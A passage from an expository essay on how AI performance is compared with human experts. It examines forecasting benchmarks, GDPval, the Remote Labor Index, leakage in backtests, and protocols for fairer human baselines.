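| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) |
| Early 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | March 2027 (February 2026 to January 2028) |

GPT-4.5's October score was 25% worse than the superforecasters' score. If chance accounted for 0.06 of each score, GPT-4.5's avoidable error would be nearly twice theirs. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the events, so nobody can say how much of either score was due to chance.

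In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent news. The p-value for a difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. The report came four months before the date projected in October and eight months before the date projected in early 2026, but within the intervals of both projections.

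However, the projections and the announcement used different standards. The projections gave the date when two trend lines would meet, while the announcement required only that the data fail to show a difference. That can happen while an AI is still somewhat worse, especially when the margins of error are wide. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems were being compared with human forecasts collected only once, in 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in their usual work they discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The company cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals. These are good reasons to doubt that AI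 has matched superforecasters at their best, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in saying so.

The comparison also favoured people by setting a single model against the median of many superforecasters. A reader commenting on the October results told the Forecasting Research Institute that this seemed a bit unfair, since combining forecasts usually cancels some individual errors. Cassi's system combines models in a similar way, so the objection applies less to the newest results.

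The type of question matters too. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions because they largely involve looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before. People can do this too, but it takes them much longer, so the same question can affect people and models differently.

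### The market price that both sides saw

The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like judgement, since many concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on these questions. But a forecaster can do well on them by copying the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions its forecast matched the price exactly.

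Dominus measured how much the market price improves forecasts, using the Brier Index, which ForecastBench now displays instead of the Brier score. The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own models had a median score of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

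The superforecasters also had the market price, and some of them used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The price therefore gave neither side an advantage over the other, but it made their scores more similar. Two forecasters who copy the market will get the same score, however well each could forecast without it.

A forecaster's improvement on the market is therefore more informative than the total score. On the adjusted scale, where zero means matching the market and lower is better, Cassi's system scored −0.0220 and the superforecasters scored −0.0173. The AI's lead of 0.0047 has a margin of error roughly five times as large, if the two scores are independent. The margin is this wide partly because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August.

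Cassi's system was also the best of hundreds of entries, and the top entry has probably had some good luck. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly stricter than it appears in Dominus's summary, because it used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompts.

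The published rankings make the change look more dramatic than it was. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the leaderboard showed the superforecasters at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell, though they had not become worse, because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions to each adjusted score before calculating the index, and that average had risen by 37%.

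The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If people and current systems answered the same questions, the comparison would no longer depend on a chain of older models.

### Metaculus's bots and professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus already compares people and AI on the same questions. It runs regular tournaments for forecasting bots and gives some of the questions to ten Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their record on the site. In spring 2026 both groups forecast the same 99 questions, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May.

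Metaculus takes the median forecast of each team on yes-or-no questions and scores the bots by

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave a 60% chance to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 66%, the bots score about −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
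| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the gap was about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result. The interval for that result is a rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935.

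Hardly anyone could have predicted this from the earlier results, which showed no improvement over four seasons. In July 2024, Metaculus' *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament* (2024) gave a 19% chance that a winning bot would beat the Pros' combined forecast before the third quarter of 2025, and none did. In July 2026, when Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead, the spring results that nearly erased it were still unpublished.

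The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had the last hour and a half of those three days and could not see what the Pros had said. Discussion probably helped the Pros, and the extra time probably helped them more than it would have helped a program. But the bots may have had fresher news than any Pro who didn't return to a question before it closed.

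Metaculus also chooses the ten members of the bot team by their scores on questions that the Pros never see, so luck on those questions does not carry over to the comparison. The choice still matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1.

A reader could describe the spring tournament as a near tie or a convincing human win, depending on whether they compared teams, individuals or questions. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages nearly matched. Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot that season, and four did in summer.

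In November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and bots compete directly. De Neufville (2026), who works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in August. "Equal" is well supported, but the evidence for "beat" is weaker because neither ForecastBench nor the Pro tournaments show a significant AI lead. Still, Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so an AI that only matches them could still be the better choice for most questions.

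### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

Two years earlier, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, had made a bolder claim in a paper titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. They used a backtest, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened while its designers try to restrict it to information from before a certain date.

Most of the objections were about whether the restriction worked. Danny Halawi, who had also built a forecasting system, questioned the assumed knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o, the date after which the model should have no information about events. Bosse and colleagues published a rebuttal of this and similar papers.

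*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the problem. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. With its stated cutoff of October 2023, it gave no date. When they told it its cutoff was November, it gave the right date, 15 November. They admit that this could have been a good guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

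Web searches can also leak information. Phan and colleagues filtered out articles containing obviously later information, but such a filter misses some. It may also remove an article whose original version would have misled the forecaster. Even correctly dated articles can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them by importance. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, before the pandemic, and got prominent results about the city's virology institute.

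Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals its answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and testers put the question to a model in 2025. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so any answer the testers already have must be "no", and a model can deduce this. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set of forecasting problems, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in roughly this way.

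These leaks help only the model when the human baseline comes from people who made their forecasts at the time. They can also be large compared with the differences being measured. If a model would normally score 0.15, and a tenth of otherwise average questions reveal their answers, its score could fall to 0.135. That improvement of 0.015 is almost as large as the superforecasters' lead in early 2026. Paleka and colleagues show that such tests cannot rule out leaks, but not that leaks produced any particular result. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this problem by using questions about the future.

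### Luck that many questions share

Questions about the future can still depend on one another. In September 2024, many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. Suppose that each of a hundred events had an 80% chance if one candidate won and a 20% chance if the other did, and that the candidates were equally likely to win. An honest forecaster would say 50% every time and score 0.25. A forecaster who assumed the first candidate would win would say 80% every time, and score 0.16 if that candidate won and 0.52 if the other did.

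The gambler does worse on average, with an expected score of 0.34, but beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who did this deliberately, aiming to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. They think it is unclear whether language models do the same, but among hundreds of entries, a few will be overconfident in the direction that turns out to be right.

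The election is hard to predict for both people and AI, and giving them the same questions does not solve this problem. A hundred questions that depend on one election contain much less information than a hundred independent ones, so the 170 questions in the earlier example would be far too few. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts that start from different dates. For the same reason, Metaculus's two near ties in 2026 are more convincing together than either would be alone.

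The mix of questions can also determine which forecaster ranks first. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no special skill on the others scores 0.125. Another has no special skill on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% events, and gets a lower and therefore better score of about 0.10. A government that wanted warning of rare disasters would be much better off with the first forecaster.

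## Professional tasks with the context cut down

Forecasting questions have to be precise so that they can be settled later. Requests at work are often vaguer, and professionals need skill to work out what the client or manager wants. GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals in 44 occupations, mostly doesn't test this skill because its prompts supply the context. OpenAI's researchers also tested prompts with much of the context removed, but apparently only on the AI.

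### How professionals wrote the tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. These include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, film editors and private detectives.

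Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. The solver gets a price list but has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards.

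Every task went through at least three reviews, and a reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the context provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them and used those for its main results. The experts reported that the tasks took about seven hours on average.

According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the people who wrote the tasks also produced the human deliverables. This gave them an advantage over the models, because they had built each request around work they already knew. Another professional with the same experience might have done worse with the same request.

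### Blind grading and the treatment of ties

In *blind pairwise grading*, a grader compares two pieces of work without knowing who produced them. GDPval's graders came from the same occupation as the task writer. They read the request and its files, then ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

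OpenAI's headline figure is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the AI's work better than the expert's (a win) or as good (a tie). Because ties count as successes, an AI exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. The table includes an invented model of this kind alongside Brand and Burnham's figures for two versions of GPT-5.2.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Score if a tie counts as half |
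| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| Invented equal of the experts | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The headline puts GPT-5.2 Pro only 3 points ahead of the other version, although it won 10 points more of its comparisons.

In the first results, from September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied against the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The original paper described this as just over half, which Patwardhan and colleagues corrected to "just under half" in a later version. Graders preferred the expert's work in the other 52.4%, so the experts were ahead even if every tie counts as a win for the model.

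That has since reversed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons with the experts, so the two would be level only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties.

Newer models are probably further ahead. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) uses another version of the test, GDPval-AA, which compares models with one another and rates them on Elo, the scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. By the standard Elo formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's work would beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. These ratings involve no human deliverables, so they can't be converted into a win rate against experts.

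A small part of the AI lead may come from hindsight. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One, for example, asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model can look up what happened, as it can in a forecasting backtest.

### How often the graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues scored the agreement between two graders as 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0.5 if only one called a tie, and 0 if they preferred opposite deliverables. Agreement averaged 70.8%. Two graders who each picked a winner by tossing a coin would average 50%.

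A simple model shows what this does to a win rate. Suppose that one deliverable is always truly better, and that each grader independently recognises it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

which gives a q of about 82%. An AI whose work was truly better on 80% of tasks would then win only about 69% of comparisons, while one that was better on half would still win 50%. Disagreement therefore pulls scores towards 50% and makes a lead on either side look smaller than it is.

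A win rate near 50% is also hard to interpret. The AI might be about as good as the expert on every task, or much better on half of them and much worse on the rest. Agreement of 71% shows that the graders weren't just guessing, but not which of these is closer to the truth. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work as better 23% of the time.

Chance adds more uncertainty. With 220 tasks and nine comparisons for each, the margin of error near 50% is between 2 and 7 points, depending on how much the nine verdicts on a task vary. The first result was only 2.4 points below 50%, which may be within that margin. The 2026 results are far too high above 50% for the margin to matter.

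### Shorter prompts for the AI

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how a model handles ambiguity by cutting the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 had to work these out, and expert graders judged its output.

GPT-5 did worse than with the full prompts, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The paper plots the drop but does not discuss its size. The experiment also used an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results.

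The paper describes new deliverables only from GPT-5 and does not indicate that people also worked from the shorter prompts. The experts' work presumably still came from the task writers, who knew everything the researchers had removed. The experiment therefore measures how much missing context lowers the model's performance, but not how much it would lower people's.

How much people would lose with short prompts could determine who wins more often. Suppose, ignoring ties, that the AI wins 40% of comparisons with full prompts and 30% with short ones, a drop of about 0.44 in log odds. If people also got the short prompts and lost the same amount, the AI would again win 40%. If people lost twice as much, it would win about 51%. OpenAI's design would show 30% in every case, because it shortens only the AI's prompts.

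It is hard to guess whether missing context would hurt the model or the professional more. A model can search a folder of files quickly, so not knowing where the data is might slow a person down more. But a professional with 14 years' experience may know better what format people in the field expect. Missing context does slow people down, since the contractors who fixed METR's code took several times as long as its maintainers.

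The results may also depend on which version of the request the graders saw, which Patwardhan and colleagues do not report. If the graders judged the work against the original request, GPT-5 lost marks for not following instructions it had never received. If they saw only the short request, they may have accepted a wider range of answers.

The result is also from 2025. OpenAI says users can give GPT-5.5 a "messy, multi-part task" and trust it to handle ambiguity, but the 84.9% in the same announcement is for well-specified work, so it doesn't show how much a current model would lose on the short prompts.

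### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work that freelancers had already done for paying clients. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 and over 6,000 hours of work in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

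At launch in October 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, although Import AI (2026), a newsletter, put it at 16.1% in July.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of tasks | Professionals wrote them | Clients commissioned them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
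| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| AI succeeds if its work is | At least as good as the expert's | At least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best first result, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other. A reader who saw only one score could conclude either that AI has overtaken professionals or that it can hardly do their work.

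Task length is unlikely to explain most of the 79-point difference, although the freelance projects took people about four times as long. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly, though scores this close to zero leave little room for a decline. Models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

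The type of output probably explains much more. Brand and Burnham note that freelance projects had to produce something evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which skews the test towards multimedia work. The AI agents also worked on Linux, where Photoshop and some other professional programs don't run, so they had to use substitutes such as GIMP. On one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude.

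Win rates within GDPval also varied by file type, though in a less expected direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, compared with 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides. Good formatting may have impressed the graders. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations and involve different work, so file type may not be the cause.

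The two tests' standards of acceptance differ less than they first appear to. Both require work to at least match the human's, so both can fail work that a client could use. In GDPval, experts rated GPT-5's losing deliverables "acceptable but subpar" nearly half the time and bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. The Remote Labor Index tells its evaluators to think like a reasonable client, which might make them stricter. But even an AI judge that proved far too lenient passed only 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, so a stricter standard can't explain much of the difference in results.

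Neither test measures how often a second professional would match the first. If two freelancers were equally good, each would match or beat the other slightly more than half the time, depending on how often they tied. So 15.8% should be compared with roughly 50 or 60% rather than 100%. By that standard, the freelancers were still well ahead of Fable 5.

The quality of the brief doesn't seem to explain the contrast either, since both tests give the AI one request with all the necessary information. But the original freelancers may have been able to ask their clients questions, and the AI could not. A written request may also convey less of what matters for an advertisement that has to build trust in a company than for a price quote.

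The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% partly reflects better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that agents originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the newest tests, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, while clients had paid freelancers about $600 on average. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time and added software, so much of the later improvement probably came from better models.

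### When a clear brief is realistic

Brand and Burnham think a complete, one-off request is more realistic for freelance work, where the person doing the job usually knows little about the client's business. GDPval's own graders considered 89% of its prompts well-specified, meaning their clarity and detail closely matched what professionals expect in practice. For a manager who already writes such instructions for a contractor, the full-prompt score is more relevant than the short-prompt one.

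Some work has to be done before anyone can write such a request. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private information, proprietary software or communication with other people. Its results support a claim that AI outperforms experts at producing well-specified deliverables, which is a large part of some of the 44 occupations and a small part of others.

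Delegating also takes time. OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, excluding human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 was 90 times faster on its own, but that an expert who reviewed its work for 109 minutes and redid the failures would finish only 1.12 times faster than an expert working alone. Putting GPT-5.5's success rate into the same formula gives about 2.3 times, if reviewing takes as long and a tie with the expert's work counts as a success. The estimate slightly understates AI's advantage because it includes no time for reviewing a human's work. But it also leaves out the time spent writing the request, and GDPval's full prompts are more than twice as long as the shortened ones.

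## Protocols for a fairer comparison

OpenAI could have given the professionals the shortened prompts too, but researchers disagree about whether a fair test should treat both sides identically or let each perform at its best.

### Identical treatment or each side at its best

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that treating humans and machines identically can hide what a system is able to do. *Competence* is what a system knows or is able to do, and *performance* is what it does in a particular test. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. But they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do know and may drop toys only because they control their hands poorly.

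Allowing for such obstacles can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they can't pronounce it, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He still did not learn its grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to compare people and machines more fairly, each with an example from image recognition:

- Limit the machine like a person. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a program call a cat a dog. When researchers made programs look through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
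- Limit the person like a machine. Programs label some patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd. But the programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- Give each side its own version of the task. As researchers cropped photographs to smaller and smaller patches, people's accuracy collapsed at a certain size, while programs' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit programs, the programs' accuracy collapsed too.

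These examples are from 2020 or earlier and concern whether machines see as people do, but the same problem affects tests of who does a job better. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a well-known case, an experiment by Lampinen. In an earlier study, people had beaten language models at grammar in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man by the door holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant "keys". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

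A few examples in a prompt are not the same as a training session, so someone still has to judge how many examples are equivalent to a given amount of training. The experiment does show that the original human lead depended on preparing only the humans.

It can be harder to agree on whether an obstacle belongs in the test. In one kind of puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that people did about as well with a reordered alphabet as with the normal one, while GPT models did much worse. According to Millière and Rathkopf, defenders of the models replied that the new alphabet required counting, which those models could not do reliably without running a program. That is a good reply if the test is meant to measure reasoning by analogy, but not if it is meant to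 measure whether the model can solve the puzzle unaided.

For the same reason, neither idea of fairness is right for every superiority claim. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, for example, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) advise testers to prevent unnecessary fatigue unless they want to know who does better at tiring work.

### The claim, the people and the tasks

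Testers should write down the claim before they collect any scores, in a form that the results could contradict. An example is "Given a triage nurse's notes and ten minutes, the AI lists the right diagnosis more often than emergency physicians with five years' experience." A claim this specific settles most of the test's design. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, similarly recommends that developers state which results would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance.

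The comparison group should match the claim. GPT-4's bar exam percentile was based on a group that did not. Cowley and colleagues also advise against using members of the research team as participants, since they may have their own ideas about how to do the task. That advice would have ruled out all five people in the 2020 ImageNet study.

The tasks should be a random sample of the work in question, including easy cases and, in medicine, patients with nothing wrong. If hard cases are rare, testers may need to include extra ones, but they can correct for this afterwards by weighting each type of case by its share of the work. Suppose that hard cases make up half of a test but only 5% of the work. The AI scores 80% on them and people score 36%, while on the easy cases the AI scores 90% and people score 92%. The AI leads by 21 points on the test (85% to 64%), but after weighting it leads by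 only 0.3 points (89.5% to 89.2%).

Cowley and colleagues suggest leaving out tasks that are too difficult or frustrating for people, because participants may stop trying. This is risky for a comparison because it removes the tasks on which an AI might be furthest ahead. Paying people well for hard tasks would be a better way to keep them trying.

### Four conditions instead of one

Testers who don't know how much a time limit or missing context affects the results can vary both. For example, people and an AI could do tasks with either a short or a long time limit, and with either a bare file or one that includes what a colleague would know.

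| Condition | People | AI | Gap (points) | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short time, bare file | 40% | 70% | 30 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Short time, full file | 55% | 78% | 23 | 1.42 | 2.9 |
| Long time, bare file | 60% | 72% | 12 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| Long time, full file | 85% | 82% | −3 | 0.96 | 0.8 |

More time reduces the gap by 18 points with the bare file and by 26 with the full one, an average of 22. The full file reduces it by 7 points with less time and by 15 with more, an average of 11. The two averages add up to the total change of 33 points, from +30 to −3.

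People gain 20 points from more time alone and 15 from the full file alone, but 45 from both together, perhaps because a full file is little use without time to read it. A study that varied only time or only the file would miss this extra gain. More time also cuts the odds ratio by about half with the bare file and by almost three quarters with the full one, so the percentage scale does not explain the extra gain.

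The relevant gap depends on the setting, so no row gives the true one. The first row applies to an emergency department that has to decide quickly about strangers, and the last to a firm whose staff know their clients and have a week to decide. The testers would have reported that AI beats professionals by 30 points if they had run only the first condition, and that it has no advantage if they had run only the last.

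A person who has done a task is no longer new to it, so each person should see each task only once but work under all four conditions, with different tasks in each. Testing more time limits would give a full curve of score against time, but it would cost more.

The testers should also add an open-book condition, since physicians did much better on hard hospital cases when they could look things up. The AI should get a search tool too. If the answers are online, the testers need unpublished tasks, or at least a record of what each side searched for. To save money, they could add the open-book condition only to the row that matches the claim.

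### The same tasks, the same material, and a checked answer key

People and AI models should do the same tasks with the same material, which is easy to get wrong. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models Spain's entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Thirty-four of the nursing and pharmacy questions came with images, but the researchers' text-only software left the images out, a difficulty human candidates didn't face. The researchers analysed those questions separately.

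Using the same tasks also allows a paired comparison, which needs fewer tasks when the two sides tend to fail the same ones. In the last row of the example, people lead by 3 points. That difference would need about 1,170 tasks to reach the usual threshold of significance if the two sides' failures were unrelated, but about 640 if half of the AI's failures were on tasks that people also failed.

Before trusting a score, testers should have several experts independently answer or mark the same tasks, and should report how often the experts agree. In the Spanish exams, experts agreed with 88% to 97% of the official answers, and the best AI configuration scored 94.8%. Above the experts' level of agreement, a higher score may only mean closer agreement with whoever wrote the key. McCaslin and colleagues ask testers to report the level of agreement between human graders, and whether anyone compared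 an automatic grader with people or with other automatic graders.

The report should then give the gap, the ratio and the odds ratio, each with an interval, because a reader who sees only one measure can't tell how much the result depends on the scale. With 200 tasks per condition and one attempt per side, the first row's gap would be 30 points, plus or minus 9, and its odds ratio would lie between 2.3 and 5.3. The last row's gap would be −3, plus or minus 7, with an odds ratio between 0.5 and 1.4, so the results wouldn't show which side was ahead. The calculation treats the two sides' results as independent. The intervals would be too narrow if a handful of people did all the tasks, since another handful might do better or worse.

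### Finding the tasks that favour one side

AI and people can have similar total scores but succeed on very different tasks. Exam designers can find such tasks with a method called *differential item functioning*, which they developed to detect questions that are unfair to some group of students. For example, second-language speakers may get a mathematics problem wrong because it is written in difficult English, even though they know the mathematics. A question shows differential item functioning if people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite being equally able overall.

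Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied this to people and AI. They gave a 22-question chemistry test, which 931 high school students had taken, to six chatbots 20 times each. One of their methods fits this formula to each question:

log odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃(R × G)

R is the number of other questions the solver got right, used as a proxy for overall ability. G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, a student and a chatbot with the same score on the other questions are equally likely to get this one right. If b₂ is not zero but b₃ is, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability. If b₃ is not zero, the advantage changes with ability.

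The students averaged 71% over the 22 questions and the chatbots 76%, but the gaps on some questions were much larger. On question 17, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs were right, while on question 6 the figures were 92% and 48%. The formula flagged ten questions, four that favoured the chatbots and six that favoured the students. An older method, which groups solvers by ability and compares odds within each group, flagged 17 questions, so the number flagged depends heavily on the method.

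To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with random students in place of the chatbots. This check is sensible, but it does not account for the fact that one chatbot tends to repeat the same mistakes across runs. Twenty runs of a chatbot therefore contain less information than 20 students do, and the method's results can seem more certain than they are.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested the same idea less directly, by comparing how hard each question was for candidates and for 12 configurations of AI models. Their simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63 if the order of difficulty was the same for both groups and the models were better by a fixed amount, even allowing for the many questions that every model got right. The actual correlation was 0.40, so a uniform AI advantage fits these exams poorly.

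A flagged task may still be fair. For example, chatbots may fail a chemistry question because they misread a diagram, but reading diagrams is part of chemistry. Testers should have experts review the flagged tasks, then report the result with and without the tasks that seem irrelevant to the claim. They shouldn't delete every flagged task, because they could then change the winner by choosing a different flagging method.

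The method also cannot distinguish lower ability from the effect of a time limit that makes every task harder for people by the same amount, because no single task stands out. Only a test with different time limits can reveal this effect.

### What published comparisons report

Many published comparisons leave out details that readers need to judge whether they are fair. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and of those, only one stated a time limit for the people and one gave their screen resolution.

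Without a human baseline, readers may compare the AI with an imagined person who makes no mistakes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias of scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. Poor reporting can therefore make an AI look worse as well as better.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of general-purpose AI models and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure reliably how people and AI differ. They also provide a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline, which researchers can use to plan a study or judge a finished one.

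STREAM addresses some of the same issues in AI companies' reports on new models. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a report with a human baseline should describe who the people were, how the testers recruited and motivated them, what scores they got, and how their test differed from the AI's. A report without one should explain why and offer another comparison.

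The question about differences between the tests matters because companies sometimes change a test. OpenAI, for example, turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. A human score from the multiple-choice version would no longer be a fair comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three companies' reports from spring 2025 differed noticeably from STREAM's criteria. STREAM judges only the reporting, so a badly designed test could satisfy it if the company described the test fully.

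Cowley and colleagues ran a small study to show what a better comparison might look like. They tested 134 people and an image recognition program on learning a new kind of object from a single example. The objects were meaningless computer-generated shapes, because people would have recognised real ones from experience. Participants saw five examples of each of five kinds of object and one example of a sixth, then sorted further objects. They also got blurred reminders, because people can't store images perfectly as a program does.

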